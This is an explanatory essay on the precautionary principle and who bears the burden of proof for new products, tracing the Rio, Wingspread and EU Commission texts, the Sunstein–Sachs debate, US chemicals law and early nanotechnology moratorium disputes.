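# The precautionary principle and the burden of proof for new technologies

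## Who must prove what: the Rio, Wingspread and European Commission texts

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for possible dangers that science has neither confirmed nor ruled out. The rules share the idea that protective action need not, or must not, wait for full scientific proof of harm. Governments have put versions of the principle into treaties on climate, biodiversity and the sea, and the European Union also applies it to food and public health. The versions otherwise differ widely, most of all over who has to prove what before a new product or activity goes ahead.

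The precautionary principle is a reaction to the rule, found in most areas of law, that a person or firm may carry on an activity until someone else shows that it does harm. Kandala (2024), in *Contemporary International Environmental Law*, likens this rule to the presumption of innocence. Chemicals policy long worked this way. Greenpeace, in *A Step Forward That Falls Short*, complained in 2001 that regulators accepted releases of hazardous substances as long as no risk assessment had proved them harmful, and that evidence of harm often emerged later.

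The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the U.S. agency for workplace safety, wanted a stricter limit on benzene, which causes cancer. Its policy for carcinogens required industry to prove that a safe level of exposure existed. In 1980, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had exceeded its powers. According to Justice Stevens's lead opinion, the default still applied, so the agency had to show that long-term exposure to ten parts per million "more likely than not" posed a significant risk to health, which it had not tried to do.

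### The parts of a burden of proof

People use "burden of proof" to mean several things. The burden of production is the duty to supply evidence, here the test data on a product's risks. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the question undecided. One party often carries both, but a law can split them. For example, it might require a manufacturer to pay for animal tests but still require the authority to prove danger before restricting sales.

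The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. For benzene it was a little better than even odds, far lower than in a criminal trial. Moving the burden of persuasion onto a manufacturer settles very little unless the standard is also set, because a product that could easily pass at "probably safe" may never pass at "certainly safe". Finally, the trigger is the degree of threat or evidence needed before the principle applies.

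How heavy these burdens are depends on the kind of ignorance involved. A fire insurer deals with risk in the strict sense because it can roughly estimate the probability of each loss from past claims. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, one can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The long-term effects of a new compound are often uncertain in this way, because nobody has yet breathed it for twenty years. A regulator who must have a probability before acting may then wait a very long time.

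Under a weak version of the principle, uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, but there is no rule on who must prove safety. Under a strong version, as the American legal scholar Noah Sachs defines it, a threatening activity is presumed to need regulation, and the proponent (the person, firm or body that wants to carry out the activity or sell the product) must overcome that presumption. Cass Sunstein, another American legal scholar, objects that shifting the burden this way forbids every option.

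The precautionary principle came from West German environmental law in the early 1970s, where lawyers called it the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, literally a principle of caring in advance. Denmark, Sweden and France adopted it, and its use spread from pollution to public health.

### Rio, 1992

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. It is two sentences long, and most of its phrases limit when or how the principle applies.

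The first sentence of Principle 15 requires states to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities", to protect the environment. It therefore requires less of poor countries than of rich ones, and nothing in Principle 15 imposes a duty on manufacturers. The principle does not mention human health, although Principle 1 of the same declaration puts human beings at the center of its concerns.

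The second sentence of Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration applies where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Either condition is enough, so serious damage that could later be repaired still counts, but minor, reversible damage does not. The text does not specify how much evidence is needed before a suspected harm counts as a threat.

Once there is such a threat, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing measures. They may still decline to act for other reasons, such as believing the money would do more good elsewhere. The phrase also does not require them to act on a hunch, since evidence that falls short of full certainty can be anything from nearly conclusive to very thin.

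The measures must also be "cost-effective". The climate convention of the same year ties that condition to securing global benefits at the lowest possible cost. The biodiversity convention, also of 1992, omits the condition and sets the trigger at a threat of "significant reduction or loss of biological diversity". These differences in wording affect how often a government has to act.

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is a weak version of the precautionary principle and does not specify who must prove safety. Principle 17 comes closest by requiring an environmental impact assessment for proposed activities that are likely to do significant harm and need a decision from a national authority. But it does not specify who must carry out the assessment, and an inconclusive assessment does not block the activity. Principle 16 states that the polluter should, in principle, bear the cost of pollution,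 but it does not address who pays for tests.

Argentina nevertheless argued that precaution reversed the burden of proof in its dispute with Uruguay over pulp mills on the river the two countries share. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might help in interpreting the treaty that governs the river, but not that it reversed the burden of proof. The court held that whoever asserts a fact must establish it, although it expected the other side to cooperate by supplying evidence in its possession. In effect, Uruguay bore a small share of the burden of production but none of the burden of persuasion on Argentina's claims.

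Kandala instead sees the law as generally shifting the burden of proof toward proponents. Some treaties support this. For example, a 1988 convention on Antarctic mining would have banned mining until it was proven not to harm the Antarctic environment, but the convention never came into force. When citing courts, Kandala relies heavily on the opinions of individual judges, which carry less weight than a judgment of the full court. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), reported that most experts do not think the principle by itself calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

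Principle 15 has gained legal weight since then, but the duty it sets out still falls on states. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to how careful a state must be. A state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" fails in its duty of due diligence.

### Wingspread, 1998

The sentence on the burden of proof that the Rio Declaration lacks came from a private meeting in Wisconsin. From January 23 to 25, 1998, 32 people met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Racine. The foundation organized the meeting with the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which links science with the public interest, and two other partners. Many of the participants were academic scientists and lawyers. The group also included environmental campaigners, a steelworkers' union official, a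 state legislator, a Swedish chemicals regulator and a farmer, but the participant list includes nobody from a chemical company.

SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records that participants thought risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt. If a product then proves harmful, the people it injured have the difficult task of proving that it, and not some other product, was responsible.

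SEHN's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* calls for precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established some of the causal links. It also places the burden of proof on the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public," which makes it a strong version of the principle.

The Wingspread statement sets a much lower threshold for precaution than Rio. It drops the words "serious" and "irreversible", and it covers threats to health as well as the environment. It also calls on corporations, communities and scientists, as well as governments, to take a precautionary approach. Read literally, it applies even to a threat of mild skin irritation. The signatories probably did not want a factory to bear the burden of proof for every possible rash, but they set no minimum severity of harm that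 would exclude such cases.

They set no standard of proof either. SEHN's announcement says that those responsible for an activity must "vouch for its harmlessness", which could mean anything from a signed assurance to a lifetime of trials. Hathcock, in *The Precautionary Principle*, takes the demanding reading and objects that absolute proof of safety is impossible, because it would mean proving that a risk does not exist. The objection is sound against a demand for certainty, but drug regulators routinely reverse the burden of proof without asking for certainty, and one of the participants had drugs in mind.

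Peter Montague of the Environmental Research Foundation reported on the Wingspread meeting in *The Precautionary Principle*, which the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP) carries. He argued that most people readily accept that drug makers must show their products are safe and effective before selling them. That rule exists, he said, because people take drugs directly into their bodies. Since landfills leak and incinerators do not fully destroy toxic chemicals, people also absorb low levels of essentially every industrial chemical, so he thought chemical producers should meet the same test. On this reading, the standard would be whatever a competent authority accepts after adequate trials. This reading does not appear in the Wingspread statement itself, and a hostile regulator could ignore it.

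The older World Charter for Nature, from 1982, shows that drafters could have been more specific. As Kandala describes it, proponents had to show that an activity's expected benefits outweighed the potential damage to nature, which they could at least argue about with figures. But the Charter also called for a halt wherever people did not fully understand the adverse effects, and that raises Hathcock's difficulty again.

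Montague also described a proposal by another participant, Robert Costanza of the University of Maryland, for shifting the burden without a ban. Before a new chemical came into use, its proponent would post a bond equal to the estimated dollar cost of the worst damage it could do. As evidence of harmlessness came in, the proponent would get the money back with interest; if damage occurred, the bond would pay for it. This gives the firm a reason to keep testing and to choose safer designs. The weakness is the initial estimate, because under Knightian uncertainty nobody may know whether the worst case would cost a million dollars or a billion, and the size of the bond determines whether the product reaches the market.

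The last part of the statement requires decisions to be open, informed and democratic, to include the people they might affect, and to examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action". Joel Tickner of the University of Massachusetts at Lowell explained the change in terms of the questions regulators ask. They had asked how safe is safe and how much contamination a person can absorb without obvious harm. They would now ask how much contamination society could avoid, what alternatives there were, and whether society needed the activity in the first place. A regulator could therefore reject a product with good safety data in favour of an alternative such as a water-based cleaner. Jack Mongoven, a public relations consultant who advised industry, called the principle antagonistic to science and a threat to "the entire chemical industry".

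### The Commission's Communication, 2000

The Wingspread statement had no legal force, but the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, had power over products. The Commission set out its position on February 2, 2000, during a trade dispute. The EU had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones and had lost the resulting case at the World Trade Organization. Evans (2000), reporting for Reuters, put the sanctions that followed at $117 million. The United States accused the EU of using precaution to disguise protectionism, while European campaigners wanted officials to apply precaution more widely.

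The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is general guidance and does not change any treaty or statute. Officials begin with a scientific evaluation that is "as complete as possible". They identify the hazard, establish how the effect varies with the dose, estimate how many people are exposed to the substance and to how much of it, and use these findings to describe the overall risk. They apply the precautionary principle only if the evaluation has identified a potentially dangerous effect but cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. There must be "reasonable grounds for concern" that the effects would be inconsistent with the EU's chosen level of protection. The Commission added that how much protection to choose is a political question.

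The Commission then went further than Rio by listing the kinds of missing evidence that do not excuse a government for waiting: proof of cause and effect, a measurable relation between dose and response, and any figure for the probability of harm. Harm with no known probability is a case of Knightian uncertainty, though the Commission did not use the term. The Commission was more careful about disagreement among scientists. Evans had seen an earlier draft that allowed the views of a scientific minority to justify action, but the final text only requires officials to take "due account" of such views.

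Greenpeace campaigner Axel Singhofen told the weekly *European Voice* (Harding, 2000) that starting with a compulsory risk assessment was diametrically opposed to the principle, whose purpose is to prevent harm before science has shown cause and effect. His argument is not quite fair to the Commission, which asked only for as much assessment as the data allow and expected some of it to be inconclusive. His objection was more plausible as a prediction about delay, since slow risk assessments were a large part of why the EU's existing chemicals policy had a reputation for failing.

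If officials find grounds for concern, they may still do nothing, or they may fund research or warn the public. Any measure must be proportional to the chosen level of protection and must not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes the only response, but officials should first consider milder ones that protect equally well, such as tighter controls or reduced exposure. They must treat comparable cases alike and be consistent with earlier measures. They must also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, in a broad sense that includes what the public will accept, and give public health more weight than economic considerations. Officials must review measures, but there is no fixed expiry date. A measure stays in place as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk remains too high to impose on society.

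The burden of proof has its own section, 6.4, and it treats two situations differently.

EU law already required prior approval for some products, so nobody could sell them until an authority had accepted evidence of their safety. The Commission named drugs, pesticides and food additives. It wrote that the legislator had "clearly reversed the burden of proof" for these substances by treating them as hazardous until someone proves otherwise. Business must do the scientific work, so it has the burden of production. Until someone can evaluate the risk to health "with sufficient certainty", authorities may approve the substance only for tests, so business also has the burden of persuasion. The Commission did not define "sufficient certainty" further. Unusually, the requirement depends on the class of product, so a new pesticide needs approval even if no study has ever cast suspicion on it. This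 strong version of the principle was in force for a short list of products long before Wingspread.

For everything else, the default remains that a user, a consumer association or a public authority may have to demonstrate the danger. In certain cases a precautionary measure must include a clause that puts the burden on the producer, manufacturer or importer, but officials decide this case by case and may not treat it as a general principle. The Commission explained, a little oddly, that such a clause gives those with an economic interest in the product the opportunity to pay for the necessary research "on a voluntary basis". It presumably thought that a firm facing a restriction would want the data that might lift it.

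It is also unclear which burden such a clause moves. The summary line at the end of 6.4 concerns only "responsibility for producing the scientific evidence", and the European Commission used "burden of proof" in the same sense in its press release that day. On that reading, the firm only has to run the studies. But EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, states that the producer must prove "the absence of danger", which is a demanding burden of persuasion.

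Environmental groups had wanted a general rule. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of more than 130 of them, had issued its position on December 14, 1999 (Boye 2000, *The Struggle for a wider use of the Precautionary Principle in EU*). The bureau called the reversed burden "a fundamental principle of precautionary action", according to *Europe accused of undemocratic revision of the precautionary principle*, a report by the environmental news service edie. It argued that reversing the burden would give firms an incentive to show that their products were safe, and that legislators would no longer lose years assembling a case before they could act. Both arguments support shifting the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of testing.

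According to edie's *EC defends precautionary principle but puts brakes on its unfettered use*, the case-by-case rule angered these groups, but the American Chamber of Commerce in Brussels welcomed the Communication, although ENDS Daily (1999) had reported "grave concern" among the Chamber's members the previous autumn. The Chamber did not speak for the US government, however, and by the end of March the *Financial Times* had reported American criticisms of the text (Smith, 2000). Some years later, the EU moved closer to the general reversal of the burden of proof that the campaigners had asked for by adopting the rule "no data, no market" for industrial chemicals.

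### One solvent under three texts

In a hypothetical case, a firm wants to sell a new solvent for degreasing metal parts. In one study, rats that breathed high doses developed liver tumors. There are no human data, and no law requires prior approval for solvents.

Under Rio, any duty to act falls on the state, but it is not obvious that the state has one. The rat study is about health and Principle 15 is about the environment, so suppose that the solvent also seeps into rivers and could do lasting damage there. The government may not then cite the missing evidence as its reason for putting off a cheap precaution such as sealed tanks, though it may cite other reasons. Principle 15 does not require anyone in particular to run the next study. If the evidence stays unclear, national law decides the outcome. Where that law follows the usual default, the solvent stays on sale with whatever precautions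 the government chose to impose.

Under the Wingspread statement, a threat to workers' health is enough reason for both the firm and the government to take precautions now. The firm must do the testing. Workers and neighbors get a say, and the discussion must cover alternatives, including cleaning the parts with soap and water or leaving them greasy. If the evidence stays unclear, the decision goes against the firm. The statement doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough to decide in the firm's favor. One regulator might accept a second rat study with no tumors, while another might ask for ten years of data on exposed workers, and the statement would support either of them.

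Under the Communication, a public authority first evaluates the rat study. It will find a hazard, little information about the dose that matters, and no record of human exposure. One credible study probably gives reasonable grounds for concern, but the authority must still decide how much risk is acceptable and weigh the consequences of acting and of not acting. A provisional exposure limit would be easier to defend than a ban. The authority or users of the solvent must do the testing, unless the authority includes a clause requiring the manufacturer to do it. If the evidence stays unclear, the limit remains for as long as the authority judges the risk too high, and the firm can keep selling the solvent within that limit. Had the firm registered the same liquid as a pesticide, with the same tumor findings in rats, it could not have sold any until an authority was satisfied that it was safe.

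## Does a shifted burden forbid every option? Sunstein's objection and the replies

A regulator who keeps a new solvent off the market until its maker proves it safe also leaves factories using what they use now, which may be worse. Cass Sunstein's objection to the strong version starts from cases like this. His *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argued that the strong version pushes regulators less in a bad direction than "in no direction at all".

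By the strong version he meant a rule under which a merely possible danger to people or the environment is enough to require regulation, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. The risk has to be scientifically plausible, but that is a low bar, and any risk that clears it creates a presumption in favor of strict controls. His argument runs as follows:

1. The strong version forbids any step that poses a threat to health or the environment, unless someone has shown that the threat is absent.
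2. In the cases that matter, regulating poses such threats, and so does doing nothing.
3. Therefore the strong version forbids every option and cannot guide a choice among them.

One of his cases is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. By the worst estimate, the old limit was causing more than a hundred deaths a year, so keeping it posed a threat. But the new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. Christine Todd Whitman, who then ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), feared that the expense would close some water companies and drive their customers to private wells that contained even more arsenic. Some economists also believe that expensive rules cause deaths by making people poorer. One published estimate is a death for every $7.25 million spent, which means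 the arsenic limit might cause nearly thirty deaths a year. Sunstein did not vouch for that figure, but under his definition a plausible possibility of harm is enough.

Nuclear power raises the same problem. A reactor might have an accident, but a country that bans reactors will probably burn more coal. Both cases are risk trade-offs, in which reducing one risk creates or preserves another. Sometimes the harm is a lost benefit, as when slow approval keeps a good drug from patients who need it.

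Sunstein accepts the weak version of the principle, which he calls a useful truism. In a poll from the late 1990s, nearly one in five Americans rejected it, agreeing that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" it is a problem. He also found the European Commission's Communication mostly sensible. He noted in passing that once the burden of proof shifts, everything depends on what the party bearing it has to show, and much of the reply to him develops that point.

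### Why the principle seems to give guidance

In both the article and *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) argues that the strong version is incoherent because it forbids every option. He says many people still think it tells them what to do because they apply it only to the risks they happen to notice.

Several habits of mind lead people to notice some risks and overlook others. People dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, so they give far more weight to a new crop's hazards than to the lives it might save. Many assume that nature is benign and worry more about a synthetic pesticide than about a natural toxin. They judge a danger likely if examples come easily to mind (the availability heuristic), and may ignore its probability altogether if the outcome is frightening enough. They also focus on one problem and miss the side effects of solving it. According to *Laws of Fear*, politicians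 and interest groups exploit these habits.

Sunstein borrows an example from the social scientist Howard Margolis. In 1993, parents in New York City demanded that schools remove their asbestos insulation, although a child's risk of cancer from it was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. The parents changed their minds after the work closed schools for weeks. Polls on the Kyoto climate treaty showed a similar shift: 59 percent of Americans supported it, but 52 percent said they would not if it cost the average household an extra $50 a month.

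This is decent evidence that people use precaution selectively, but a careful legislature might still do better. Biases can also lead to too little precaution. Sunstein accepts that officials can be shortsighted and that people tend to be too optimistic about risks, and a precautionary rule works against both.

### Sachs's defense

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, denies that the strong version forbids every step whose safety is unproven. In his version, the burden of proof shifts only when a threat is serious, and he declined to adopt the Wingspread wording because it lacks the word "serious". The proponent can then overcome the presumption by showing that the risk is acceptable, without having to show that it is zero. Until then, the default could be a warning label or a limit on how people use the product instead of a ban.

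Sachs leaves the standard of proof to the statute. A legislature might require the proponent to show "no substantial risk" or that the benefits exceed the risks. Under the second standard, the proponent has to do the cost-benefit analysis that critics of the principle usually want the government to do.

He accuses Sunstein of attacking a caricature drawn from two obscure sources: Senate testimony by the president of Friends of the Earth, and the final declaration of a 1994 conference on European seas. The accusation is only partly fair. Sunstein did pick an extreme formulation, but the Wingspread statement is loose enough for a critic to read it that way without distorting it.

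The best evidence for Sachs is American drug law. Since 1962, nobody has been allowed to sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, and the maker must supply the evidence that it is safe and effective. Knowingly breaking the rule can bring ten years in prison. This presumption against new drugs is about as strong as a presumption gets, yet the FDA routinely approves drugs with known side effects, and the American drug industry has remained highly inventive. Some patients still die because of delays in approval, as Sunstein said. The FDA has responded with three programs that speed up its handling of important new drugs while keeping the burden of proof on the firm.

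It is harder to deny that regulation carries its own risks, and Sachs mostly doesn't. He points out that every American state requires doctors to have a license. Licensing keeps untrained people from performing surgery, but it also limits the supply of doctors, in a country where 65 million people lived in areas with too few health professionals. Legislators chose licensing anyway, which shows that a legislature can shift the burden knowing the risks of doing so. It does not show that they chose licensing on precautionary grounds, since they presumably thought untrained surgeons worse than a shortage of trained ones, which is the kind of comparison Sunstein wants them to make.

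A treaty or statute can also account for the risks that precaution itself creates. Critics of precaution often say that banning the pesticide DDT lets malaria spread. The 2001 Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants bans DDT worldwide but exempts countries that register to use it against mosquitoes.

Sachs doubts that anyone can calculate most trade-offs in advance. An arsenic limit might push people onto private wells, for example, but it is very hard to estimate how many would switch or how contaminated their wells are. He fears that industry will use such possibilities to delay regulation. In 2008 Congress banned several phthalates, plastic softeners that can disrupt hormones, from children's toys. Manufacturers might have switched to something worse, but Sachs sees no reason to give that speculation as much weight as a documented harm. His argument is in some tension with the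 strong version of the principle, which exists to give weight to harms that nobody has fully documented. A fair rule would require the same minimum of evidence for the dangers of acting as for the dangers of waiting.

Sunstein and Sachs disagree mainly about whether the rule should treat firms and regulators differently. The strong version puts the burden on the proponent of a product, so strictly speaking it never forbids a regulator to regulate. Sunstein can answer that a death for lack of a drug is as bad as a death from a drug. Sachs defends the different treatment on the grounds that the firm makes the profit and is well placed to do the research, while the people who absorb a chemical usually haven't agreed to it and often can't prove years later which product hurt them. Those are good reasons to make firms investigate, but not to give one kind of death more weight than another.

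### When the regulator has the burden

The United States left the burden of proof for industrial chemicals on the government. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. A firm with a new chemical had to notify the agency and wait 90 days, but it did not have to run safety tests. Only 15 percent of the notices contained health or safety data. More than 60,000 older chemicals stayed on the market without testing unless the EPA ordered it. To order tests, the agency first needed substantial information about the risk, which the tests were meant to provide. Each order took two to ten years.

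By 2011, according to Sachs, the EPA had required tests on about 200 of the 84,000 chemicals that firms had put on the market, and had restricted five. The law also rewarded what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "strategic ignorance", because a firm that ran no tests had no bad results to give the agency or a plaintiff's lawyer.

In 1989 the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, a known cause of cancer. The law it used allowed only the "least burdensome" rule that would deal with the risk. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not worked out the costs and benefits of milder measures. The judges also pointed out that many substitutes for asbestos cause cancer too, a trade-off that Sunstein cites. In the next twenty years the EPA did not use the same power against any chemical already on the market.

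The act combined a burden on the regulator with an unusually demanding standard, so its failure does not show which of the two was responsible. A 2016 reform is a partial test, because for older chemicals it eased the standard but left the burden on the regulator. Congress dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to judge whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. It also set deadlines for reviewing chemicals already in use and made it easier for the EPA to order tests. In March 2024 the EPA issued a ban on chrysotile asbestos, the only kind that American firms still imported. A regulator can evidently ban a substance while bearing the burden, though nearly eight years is slow for one that doctors had known to be deadly for decades.

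The 2016 reform did move part of the burden for new chemicals. Before then, a firm could start production if the EPA did nothing for 90 days. Now the EPA must first find that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. If it has too little information to decide, it must restrict the chemical.

Sachs had wanted a bigger shift, but only for chemicals that have dangerous properties, such as causing cancer, or that turn up widely in people's blood. The maker could keep selling such a chemical by showing that the actual risk was small, that limits on exposure could control the risk, or that the benefits outweighed it.

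He would reserve the strong version for serious threats that milder methods cannot handle. A hurricane, an epidemic or an old waste dump has no proponent to carry the burden. He also thinks that arguing over burdens of proof would only distract governments from cutting greenhouse gases. Advance review is expensive and needs highly trained staff. He is content with insurance and lawsuits for chainsaws, skydiving and surgery.

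A shifted burden does not forbid every option if a statute supplies a sensible trigger and a standard that firms can meet. Part of Sunstein's objection still holds, however, because the strong version of the precautionary principle does not specify which threats should shift the burden, how much proof is enough or how long a product should wait. Lawmakers can choose the trigger and standard well only by comparing the harm from bad products with the harm from delaying good ones.

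### An invented drug

In an invented example, a new drug would save 100 lives a year for ten years. There is a probability *p* that it has a hidden defect, in which case selling it would cost a net 20,000 lives. A one-year trial would reveal the defect for certain and harm nobody. The regulator can ban the drug, release it now or require the trial first. The expected number of lives saved is:

- ban: 0
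- release now: 1,000(1 − *p*) − 20,000*p*
- test first: 900(1 − *p*)

| Probability of a defect | Ban | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 979 | 899 |
| 1% | 0 | 790 | 891 |
| 5% | 0 | −50 | 855 |

Compared with immediate release, the trial leads to 100 more deaths if the drug is sound and prevents 20,000 if it is defective. If *p* is the probability that the drug is defective, testing beats immediate release when 20,000*p* is greater than 100(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 0.5 percent. Testing also beats a ban unless the drug is certain to be defective. The strong version of the principle, as Sunstein reads it, forbids all three options because each could lead to deaths, but anyone who knows *p* can rank them.

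If everyone agrees that *p* is 2 percent, it hardly matters who has the burden of persuasion, because either side can show that the trial is justified. But the burden decides the outcome if *p* could be anything from 0.01 to 10 percent and only the trial can narrow it down. If the agency must show that *p* is above 0.5 percent, it will fail, the drug will go on sale, and the firm will have little reason to run the trial. If the firm must show that *p* is below 0.5 percent, it will fail too, but it will then have every reason to run the trial. A mistaken delay would lead to 100 deaths and a mistaken release to 20,000, so the burden belongs on the firm.

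A strict standard of proof can reverse this result. If the agency required five years of trials, testing would be better than immediate release only if *p* were above about 2.4 percent. If it required ten years, the drug would be useless by the time it was legal, so the requirement would amount to a ban.

### Catastrophes with unknown odds

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson claimed that precaution becomes incoherent once someone turns it into an exact rule based only on the chance of catastrophe. As Stewart (2024) restates it in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, the rule is to prefer the act with the smaller chance of catastrophe and to treat acts with equal chances as equally good. Suppose two drugs each have a 1 percent chance of a deadly defect, but one is more likely to cure its patients. The rule treats them as equally good. But Peterson also assumes that an act is better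 if its bad outcomes are less likely and everything else is the same. That assumption makes the likelier cure the better drug, which contradicts the rule.

Another philosopher, Boyer-Kassem, objected in 2017 that Peterson's proof requires people to rank every outcome by likelihood and value, which they often cannot do in the cases where precaution matters most. Stewart proved that the contradiction arises even without that assumption. A defender of precaution could drop the clause about ties and let other considerations decide between equally dangerous acts, as Stewart partly concedes. Peterson and Stewart have further proofs against a rule without that clause, but these rest on extra assumptions. All of these proofs concern rules for ranking acts, so they do not show that a law requiring a drug company to run trials is incoherent.

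Sunstein proposes replacing the precautionary principle with a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" and close attention to costs and benefits. He says regulators should act against catastrophic worst cases, but only, in words that Sachs quotes, "when the costs of reducing those dangers are not huge" and the money is not more urgently needed elsewhere. Sachs objects that the rule would rarely apply, because preventing a catastrophe such as severe climate change nearly always costs a great deal.

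The reasoning behind the rule resembles maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. *Laws of Fear* describes maximin as especially important for extremely bad outcomes to which science cannot assign a probability. In the drug example, the worst case of immediate release is 20,000 deaths, while the worst case of either a ban or a trial is that no lives are saved. Maximin therefore rules out immediate release, but it ranks the ban and the trial equally, even though the trial might save 900 people and the ban will save nobody.

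In later work on Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein defends maximin against the common charge that it only suits people with infinite risk aversion. That charge assumes people know the probabilities, which they don't under Knightian uncertainty. He thinks pure cases of such uncertainty are rare, since regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities.

He also shows how maximin can go wrong. Suppose a new technology would bring in $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, with unknown odds. Maximin favors a ban, which is silly if society can easily absorb the loss. A country that spent all its money on preventing one possible catastrophe might also have nothing left to deal with lesser harms that are almost certain. Sunstein would therefore ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people give up by avoiding it. Regulators can often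 answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities.

Artificial intelligence is one of Sunstein's examples. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of AI doing horrific harm within fifty years is 10 percent or 60 percent. He does not think maximin settles the matter, because eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. But he considers strong protective measures reasonable, even if some prove unnecessary, when a genuine catastrophe is possible, its odds are unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent.

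## Nanotechnology: from a call for a moratorium to "no data, no market"

Regulators had no estimates of how likely nanotechnology was to cause harm either when campaigners demanded a halt to part of it in 2002. Nanotechnology means engineering matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter), and people used the word for both manufactured nanoparticles and molecular manufacturing. Firms were already selling nanoparticles, which are tiny grains or tubes of materials such as titanium dioxide and carbon, in sunscreens, paints and tennis racquets. Molecular manufacturing was still only a prospect, and while its best-known advocate, the engineer K. Eric Drexler, expected machines to build whole cars or houses atom by atom one day, many scientists thought they never would.

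Campaigners applied the shifted burden of proof both to materials already on sale, such as titanium dioxide powder, and to proposed atom-by-atom factories. A company that sells the powder can test it on rats and report the results, but someone who hopes to build such a factory has nothing to test yet.

### The call for a halt

ETC Group, a Canadian organization that campaigns on new technologies and corporate power, called for a moratorium in *No Small Matter!* (2002). It asked the heads of state who were about to meet in Johannesburg to stop commercial production of new nanomaterials immediately. A meeting at the EPA that March had prompted the call. Researchers from Rice University reported there that nanoparticles were accumulating in the livers of laboratory animals and that living cells absorbed them. One of the researchers, Mark Wiesner, wondered whether carbon nanotubes were "the next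 asbestos", since they are long and needle-like, as asbestos fibers are. He also thought they posed little threat for the time being because they clump together. The findings were evidence that nanoparticles get into bodies, which is a good reason to run tests, but nobody had yet shown that they made anyone ill.

ETC had a stronger case against the regulators. The FDA had long accepted ordinary titanium dioxide as an opaque white sunblock. Nanoscale titanium dioxide is transparent, so it did not fit the FDA's definition, which required opacity. The agency dropped that requirement, treated the new powder as a grade of the old ingredient, and said it knew of no evidence of a safety concern. Manufacturers did not have to supply new data, because tests on larger particles had already met the burden of proof.

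ETC Group's *The Big Down* (January 2003) explicitly put the burden of proof on "the proponent of a new technology". It repeated ETC's call for a moratorium on nanomaterials and added that molecular manufacturing must not proceed, "even in the laboratory", until society had understood and assessed it. Pat Mooney, who ran ETC, told Semiconductor Digest (2003) that the moratorium could be short if scientists agreed on safety protocols and accepted government oversight. Nanoparticle makers could help meet those conditions, but for molecular manufacturing the demand was close to self-defeating, because most of the evidence about its dangers would have to come from the laboratory work that ETC wanted to stop. ETC also believed that people need a full generation to understand what a new technology will do, which as a standard of proof would mean waiting about twenty-five years.

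The law professor Glenn Harlan Reynolds compared ETC's demand to a moratorium on faster-than-light travel, because "no one is doing it anyway". He was exaggerating slightly, since one American company, Zyvex, was trying. But the threat might have been too speculative to trigger the precautionary principle in a European court. Heselhaus (2010) recounts in *Nanomaterials and the Precautionary Principle in the EU* that EU judges had ruled, in a case brought by the drug company Pfizer, that a preventive measure needs some support in scientific data and cannot rest on "mere conjecture".

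### Would a ban drive research underground?

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a policy group in New York, replied to ETC within days in *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003). The center took molecular manufacturing seriously and thought it dangerous, but argued that a global shutdown would drive the research underground and might create an unstable black market. It also complained that ETC had grouped together technologies that need separate rules.

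The center's president gave the reasons in *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2003). Molecular manufacturing would grow out of ordinary work in chemistry, medicine and electronics, and no country would risk letting a rival have it first. If responsible people held back, less responsible people would develop it, and everyone else would understand it too poorly to respond. Treder rejected what he called the strict form of the precautionary principle, which requires inaction whenever action might be risky. He accepted an "active" form, under which people look for the least risky plan that could work. He proposed a single worldwide development program, followed by widespread but restricted use of the results.

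The argument has some force for a technology with military uses. But a single worldwide program would need about as much policing as a ban, since every rival project would have to close. The argument also does little to answer the demand about nanoparticles, because a black market in products like transparent sunscreen seems unlikely.

### The Royal Society's middle course

In June 2003 the British government asked its national academies of science and engineering to study the whole field. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published their findings in *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004). They saw no justification for a moratorium, given appropriate regulation, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Latest UK findings call for caution, regulation, research*. But they agreed with ETC about the loophole. In *UK study calls for extra safety measures for nanotechnology*, Kalaugher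 (2004) quoted the working group's chair, Ann Dowling, as saying that nanoparticles behave differently from larger particles of the same chemical and yet "their production does not trigger additional testing". The academies wanted regulators to assess nanoparticles as new chemicals.

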